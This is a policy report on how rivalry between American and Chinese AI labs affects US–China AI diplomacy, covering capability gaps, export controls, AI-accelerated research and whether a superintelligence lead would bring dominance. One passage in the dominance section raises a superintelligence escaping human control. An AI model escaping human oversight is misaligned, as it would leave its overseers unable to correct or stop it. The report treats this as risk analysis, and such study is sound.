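# How competition between frontier AI labs shapes AI diplomacy between the great powers

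## Who is competing, and how does that competition reach diplomats?

AI diplomacy covers governments' dealings with each other over artificial intelligence, including which dangers they warn each other about, which technology they sell or withhold, and what limits they accept. The United States and China dominate it because companies in those two countries train nearly all of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies are called "AI labs", whether they are startups or divisions of a giant like Google. Most labs are commercial firms competing for customers, engineers and investment. But their models now affect hacking, weapons and economic growth, so presidents and foreign ministries have become concerned with the competition between them.

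### The labs

In the United States, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) lead, followed by Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI. The Chinese field is about as crowded. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) lists the main Chinese companies as Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind Kimi; DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025; Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models; and the technology group Alibaba, which makes Qwen. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is another. Some of these are still small businesses. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, although investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026.

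Frontier AI labs compete heavily with others in their own country, which talk of a race between two countries obscures. On October 27, 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of model ability and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Those two companies held the top five places, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. OpenAI is therefore the rival most likely to take Anthropic's customers in the near term. In China, too, CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of companies were competing for the domestic lead. A lab that slows down for an international agreement therefore risks losing ground at home first, unless the rules also bind its domestic rivals.

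### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Both ideas are loose, and people who accept these definitions still disagree about how to tell when an AI meets them. Since September 2026, the White House has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, so an American statement about SI may only be about today's chatbots.

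The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A closed model stays on computers its maker controls, and customers use it over the internet. Chinese labs have published the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed.

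Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer part of the other model's ability. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring technology abroad. In AI, they mainly cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, and models.

### How far apart are the two countries?

The best public Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, according to most estimates from 2026. That range is a more reliable guide than the percentages in headlines.

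The best-known percentage for the gap between American and Chinese models is 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings are calculated from these votes and work much like chess ratings. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score. But ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing anything about the models. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

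That small gap reflects how well the models please people in a chat. It is weak evidence on whether a model can carry out a long research task or break into a network. It also does not show a collapse from the gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points that The Next Web gives for May 2023, because those figures came from standard tests rather than votes.

Artificial Analysis comes closer to measuring work. Its index combines nine tests of coding, science, office tasks and general knowledge, but the result depends heavily on which tests are included. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the version in use until late October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests and put 60% of the weight on ones with private questions or answers. Kimi fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. The Chinese model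 had trailed the top model by 3 points and now trailed it by 12, although no lab had changed anything.

There are two plausible reasons. Developers may have tuned their models, on purpose or not, to material that resembles the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. It found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although faulty hosting by outside providers can make Chinese models look worse than they are. The other reason is that the new mix rewards different skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, yet Kimi beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. Both reasons are probably partly true.

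The comparison on the same index depends heavily on whether "released" means that the model's weights are public. In late October, Moonshot had not published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models that anyone could download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. All these scores predate the November releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.4.

To estimate the gap in months, an evaluator takes the Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests into one scale. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each run their own tests. Semafor reported AISI's result for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

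| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, previewed in April 2026, and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 of June 2026, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | About 6 months |
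| Semafor, on AISI's tests | Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Several rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have differed little in 2026 because Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models. A bigger problem is measuring the lag in months, because when progress speeds up, a six-month lag represents a larger difference in ability than it did a year earlier.

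An average can also hide a large gap in hacking, the skill that worries governments most. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the strongest models did in about 20 cases. But it did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes used few tests and called the results preliminary. CAISI is also an interested party, because the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and it describes itself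 as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Its estimates are close to Epoch AI's, which is some reassurance.

Public rankings cannot cover models that labs keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. AISI tested a preview and saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so either side could be stronger than the rankings suggest. The American lead is probably larger than it appears, but outsiders cannot check.

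The figures also don't show where Chinese labs' ability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States, through means such as distillation or smuggled chips. The derived part seems to be substantial. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. When American labs got better at blocking this practice, Z.ai fell behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to people familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This matters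 for any negotiation over slowing down, because if Chinese labs' progress depends partly on American labs' work, today's lag is a poor forecast of how fast Chinese labs would move if the American labs stopped.

Model ability is also only one measure of who is ahead. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of short expert comments, points out that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from facial recognition to drug discovery, and that each country is stronger in some areas than in others. Chinese firms are arguably ahead in using AI in industry and in winning users across the Global South.

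### Four routes from the labs to the diplomats

The most general way lab competition reaches diplomats is through beliefs about national power. If the country with the best AI will dominate the others, a lab's lead is a national asset and any agreement that slows the lab looks like a concession. In *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though others regard the idea of a national lead in AGI as speculation.

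New models and accidents can also frighten governments into talking to each other. Mythos is the clearest case. Within weeks of Anthropic announcing the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about keeping such models away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

Competition also gives governments things to trade, because labs need chips, computing power and access to other companies' models, and a state can grant or refuse permission for each. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. Moonshot, a leading lab, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

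Finally, the labs themselves advise officials, lobby for rules and hold technical knowledge that negotiators lack. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged Washington in July 2026 to tighten export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but it also competes with the companies that those controls would slow down.

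## Would the first country to build superintelligent AI dominate the others?

A lab's lead would matter most to diplomats if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others for good. A lead that large is called a "decisive strategic advantage". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), defines it as a technological or other advantage big enough for "complete world domination". A country with this advantage would end up in a position of strategic dominance.

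The argument that superintelligence would give its builder this advantage has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed it up, and each better model speeds it up further.
2. The country that gets there first pulls away, so a small lead becomes a large one.
3. That country turns its better AI into military and economic power.
4. Its rivals can neither catch up nor deter it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that the first country to build superintelligent AI would dominate the others the "dominance doctrine". It points out that dominance also depends on the builders keeping control of the system, because no country dominates if a superintelligence escapes human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls any analysis that ignores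 this possibility "drastically incomplete". A company would probably build the system, so its government would also have to be able to direct how the company used it.

### Who has made the argument?

Bostrom argues that the answer depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other begins the same transition. If it takes many years, several projects will probably reach superintelligence at around the same time, and none would necessarily dominate. His argument applies to projects run by either states or companies.

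Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). As Amadori and colleagues quote him, he thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from far better AI. He expected robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference if China accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence.

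Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits with countries willing to join. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. But he wrote only that the democracies "may be able to" make their advantage durable, a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's.

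*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Despite the advantage they described, they opposed a bid for monopoly because they expected rivals to see it coming and sabotage it. A government can therefore accept that superintelligence would bring dominance and still have good reason not to race for it.

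### How fast could a lead grow?

The second step is easy to work through using "time horizons", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work.

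Suppose the leading country is six months ahead, which is within the range of most 2026 estimates of the American lead. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's models can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower's (6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67 doublings, and 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2). The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers, so the follower's would reach about 8.5 hours.

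Now suppose that the leader's AI speeds up its research so much that its doubling time falls to one month, while the follower's stays at 3.6 months. After six more months, the leader's task length has grown 64-fold, and its models can complete tasks of about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. The follower has only just reached 27 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will need almost 22 months to reach the leader's current level.

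| Leader's doubling time | What the follower does | Gap after six months | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 6 months |
| 1.8 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months |
| 1 month | Doubles every 3.6 months | 64 times | 22 months |
| 1 month | Copies each of the leader's models a month late | 2 times | 1 month |

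The factor of 64 holds only if the follower gains nothing by copying. If the follower can get the leader's models when they are a month old, the gap is a factor of 2, however long the leader's acceleration lasts.

The one-month doubling time is also only an assumption. A country whose models handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as powerful, or even 64 times as good at AI research. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test results can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. Task length is measured in a real unit, hours, but an extra hour might make a huge practical difference at one point on the scale and almost none at another.

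### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They looked at how quickly scores were rising on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

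These numbers are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check its reasons.

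Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speedup would mean AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If better algorithms account for the whole speedup, they must be arriving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, doubling the pace through labor alone takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times as much labor. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

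Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether it will compound. He describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. METR's findings made him much more confident that better models supply more labor, but only slightly changed his view on whether extra labor can keep speeding up progress without more chips. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop any acceleration early on, but a shortage could still start to matter later, and some new algorithms may only help in larger training runs. Davidson calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

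Much of the other evidence from 2026 suggests that the speedup is real but narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically. Research also depends on judgment, where models are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff considered none of them useful.

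Benchmarks may also overstate how much research work models can do inside a lab, because real research tasks are messier than test questions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's tasks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times as long as those Google saw. This gap undermines any forecast that treats METR's task lengths as hours of real research, though it does not show that AI's help is small.

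AI is probably speeding up AI research at the leading labs, perhaps by a factor of two at Anthropic. That is enough to take the first step of the argument seriously, but nobody has publicly shown that the speedup keeps producing further speedups.

### Would a small lead become a large one?

If leads in AI were already self-reinforcing, followers should be falling further behind. In a 2023 pitch deck for investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By late 2026, OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic, and the best public Chinese models were still only months behind. The prediction was about the models that come next, so it could still come true, but there is little sign of it yet in public models.

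However, the gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a six-month lag meant that the leader's AI could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's. At today's doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks 3.2 times as long.

The strongest reason to expect followers to keep up is that AI is easy to copy. A rival can distill a model, hire people who know how it was built, or steal the weights, which fit on ordinary hard drives. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any advantage "ephemeral". The history of the atomic bomb partly supports this. The American monopoly lasted only four years, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of an American design that spies had passed on. Anthropic evidently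 worries about copying too, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A leader can make its best models harder to copy by keeping them for internal use, so that rivals can't distill them. This means giving up sales, which labs need to pay for chips, but Anthropic has already withheld one model, Mythos, from the public. Rivals could still steal a model, though they would need chips to run it. If AI systems do most of the research, a country's supply of chips largely determines how many AI researchers it has. A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power could match the quality of the leader's model by stealing it, but could run only about a fifth as many copies.

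One American company would also probably gain a runaway lead over the others before any country gained one over its rivals. The leading American labs are much closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals. If one of them pulled away, the other American labs would fall behind along with the Chinese ones, and some of their staff and ideas might end up abroad.

Whether a lead grows depends as much on secrecy and chips as on the models. As long as labs keep selling access to their best models, followers will probably stay close behind. That becomes much less certain if a lab hides its best systems and AI does most of its research.

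### Would better AI make a country more powerful?

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence could give its owner a decisive edge. One is a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm an enemy's cyber defenses and disable its command systems. The other is a surge in scientific discovery and industrial output that changes the distribution of power between countries. Amadori and colleagues list more specific possibilities, including swarms of autonomous drones, biological weapons and factories that rapidly expand their own production.

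For most of these, a country would have to build things as well as invent them. Skeptics such as the political scientist James Fearon argue, according to Rendall and colleagues, that even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they are useful. A superintelligence could quickly design a better interceptor, but somebody would still have to mine the metal, build the factory and train the crews. Hacking is the main exception. New attack software needs no factory, so an AI lead would probably give a country more power there first.

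Many people who doubt the dominance argument think of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't see large productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings and ways of working around it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that such technologies most benefited the countries that spread them widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented them. On this view, a country whose best model is six months behind could still gain more from AI than the leader if its factories, hospitals and army used it better.

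The obvious reply is that superintelligence, unlike electricity, could redesign a factory. If AI can do the engineering and management needed to adopt a new technology, the decades of delay might shrink to a few years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds to an explosion in technological progress once AI outperforms people at most tasks, in which progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. These researchers know AI well but are not necessarily experts on factories or armies.

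The comparison with electricity is convincing for AI like today's, which still needs people to fit it into their work, but it is weaker for superintelligence. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a sensible middle position, expecting AGI to bring its owner military advantages but considering them uncertain, easy to overstate, and smaller for the first mover than they look. A country with a long lead would very likely become stronger, but how much stronger would depend on how long the lead lasted, because that strength would take time to build.

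### Could a rival still deter the leader?

Even a much stronger country can't impose its will on a rival that can destroy its cities. To dominate China or Russia completely, the leading country would have to neutralize their nuclear weapons. People who think this is possible suggest that AI could do it by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defense that stops every missile. AI might also hack the systems that launch the missiles.

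Fearon makes the main case that the first country to build superintelligent AI would not dominate the others. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, he argues that other states could thwart attempts at domination with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the RAND Corporation.

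A country that fears for its submarines can make them quieter or send out decoys. It can protect its mobile launchers by moving them more often and building fake ones, answer a missile defense with more warheads, and keep its launch systems off computer networks. Its own AI can help with all of these countermeasures, even if that AI is six months or two years behind.

The defender could also retaliate even if only a small part of its force survived. Suppose it has 200 warheads able to reach the attacker. A surprise strike that destroys 90% of them leaves 20, and a missile defense that stops 90% of those lets two through, which could kill millions of people. The attacker would need both the strike and the missile defense to work almost perfectly the first time, and it could never rehearse them against the real enemy. Its leaders would have to rely on an AI's prediction that both would work,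 and they could lose cities if it was wrong.

Rendall and colleagues object that nobody can say with much confidence what a superintelligence could do. People speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, which does not make it improbable. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it supports the conclusion that we don't know what would happen much better than the conclusion that the leading country would dominate.

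A better reply to Fearon is that countermeasures take time. New submarines take years to build, and a leader whose AI improved from month to month might find a way around the existing ones first. This matters less if the leader also needs years to build its sensors and interceptors, because the defender can see them coming and respond. The danger is greatest if the leader needs only software, for example to break into a rival's command systems without being noticed.

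The leader might also gain power over other countries without disarming them. It could grow so rich that they had to accept its terms on trade and technology, or it could quietly hack rival AI projects, keeping each attack too small to justify a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have protected North Korea from invasion without making it rich or influential. If China or the United States lost the race, it could end up in a milder version of the same position, safe from conquest but with much less say over the rest of the world. That would be very bad for the loser, but it would fall short of the "complete world domination" in Bostrom's definition.

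A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, presents a dilemma for people who want to race to build AGI. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't "rule the world", and if AGI threatens deterrence, it gravely endangers international security no matter who wins. The second point is persuasive, because a country that expected to lose its deterrent might act before that happened. But it doesn't quite refute the case for racing, since a government might accept that danger and still prefer to be ahead.

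The claim that rivals could not deter the leader is the most doubtful of the four steps. At least some evidence shows that AI speeds up AI research, and a lead could plausibly grow and make a country stronger. There is no comparable support for the idea that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, and anything short of near-perfect success would leave the attacker open to catastrophe. The claim that a small lead would keep growing is the second most doubtful, because it depends on how well labs can keep their secrets.

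Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, and that the contest to build superintelligent AI has one only if the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but "there is no GDP race". If deterrence holds, a country that is behind when the first superintelligence appears could suffer badly and still catch up later.

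## How did American officials come to see AI as a race with China?

American officials began to describe AI as a race with China around 2017, years before most of them paid much attention to superintelligence. At first they worried about military power and economic competition in general. The strongest form of this "race narrative" is that the two countries are competing for AGI or superintelligence, and that the winner will dominate the loser permanently. That idea spread through government mainly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it never fully replaced the older worries. An official who says that the United States must win the AI race may therefore mean something much weaker.

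### China's 2017 plan and the first warnings

In 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes its aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. The plan called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. It also listed a lack of high-end chips among the reasons China was behind.

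Americans had good reason to read the plan as a challenge, since it described AI as an international competition and tied it to national security. But setting a target for the size of an industry is normal economic policy, and very different from planning to build superintelligence before anyone else and lock other countries out.

The 2030 goal still comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI, according to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes an early reaction to the goal in a sponsored piece in *The Atlantic* by the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. They compared the contest to the space race and thought it might matter more.

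AI companies soon began using the argument. According to reporting by *The New Yorker* that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". The report describes private conversations, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, at least one lab was already telling officials about a race to AGI when China's published plan was about industry and national power.

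Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation. In 2018, he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind them. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His change of position looks opportunistic, but by 2018 Facebook had failed to enter the Chinese market and had real reasons to see Chinese companies as rivals.

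The military was also worried about China. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the Pentagon on AI. Suppliers made the same case to Congress. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. Wang's testimony may have helped, but Esper was seeking this kind of work regardless of it.

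The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, brought these concerns together. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of its other members came from the tech industry. In its 2021 report, the commission said that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, for closer ties between the military and AI companies, and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

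Some of the people behind this work then went into government. *Transformer* reports that *WIRED* traced the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so public excitement over chatbots can't explain them, but some of the officials involved were already thinking about AGI.

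### How AGI became the finish line

After ChatGPT's release, the belief spread among policymakers in Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. This made the competition look like a race to build AGI first.

The best evidence that Biden's officials took the AI race with China seriously is what they told journalists in private. In January 2025, the news site Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". It also reported that the team had calculated every move to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch", a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. The officials had less to gain from exaggerating in these conversations than in a speech or a budget hearing, although officials who talk to reporters on background are still trying to shape the coverage.

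In Congress, the idea of a race with China was often used to argue against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses frequently appealed to competition between countries and linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and several senators later made the same link. This order is only weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded them, because the senators may already have held that view. One speaker also warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American rules would hand China the lead. If China has its own rules, American rules would give it an advantage only if they slowed companies down more.

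The strong form of the race narrative appeared in an official document in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. Altman had reportedly said seven years earlier that China had such a program for AGI.

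The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less reassuring than it sounds. American scientists pushed for that project because they feared a German bomb. The United States did build the bomb, but it was mistaken in believing the race was close, since the German program was nowhere near producing one.

### The race under Trump

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. On January 21, Wang addressed Trump in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*, which read "America Must Win the AI War". Although Wang wanted the United States to stay ahead, later that year he co-wrote *Superintelligence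 Strategy*, which opposed a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

Democrats used the same language. Within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 convinced many Americans that they were falling behind.

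In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, giving AI companies a chance to shape the new administration's policy directly. In its March submission, OpenAI said that the right policies would help American AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and let companies train models on copyrighted material. Building data centers faster has an obvious connection to national strength, but the copyright proposal would mainly have helped OpenAI and its competitors avoid paying authors and publishers, although a lab that can legally use more data may also build a better model.

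*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national security argument that OpenAI made throughout the major AI companies' responses. The Senate then held a hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". Lawmakers there worried that the American lead was shrinking fast, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). One statement at the hearing was that the United States should "outrace" China in innovation rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

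The White House published the strategy in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its first line says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

The Action Plan used "dominance" in a different sense from Bostrom and Aschenbrenner. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively ...". For Sacks, the United States would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting this stack as the administration's new priority, replacing an earlier consensus that national security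 came before selling key technology to rivals.

These two versions of the race have different consequences for diplomacy. A contest over market share has no final winner, because a country that loses customers one year can win them back the next. Governments in that contest can agree on safety rules as long as the rules burden both sides about equally. In a race to AGI with a permanent winner, even a short delay could be disastrous. An American official can switch from one version to the other while using the same slogan.

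Trump's statements in September 2026 show how hard it is to tell the two apart. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, and suggested that winning would help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also supported "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security.

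By then, some leading Democrats had moved away from seeing AI as a race. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited AI company leaders' own statements when he called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". Schumer had treated a Chinese model as a wake-up call in January 2025, but twenty months later the AI companies' warnings about their own models had become a competing reason to act.

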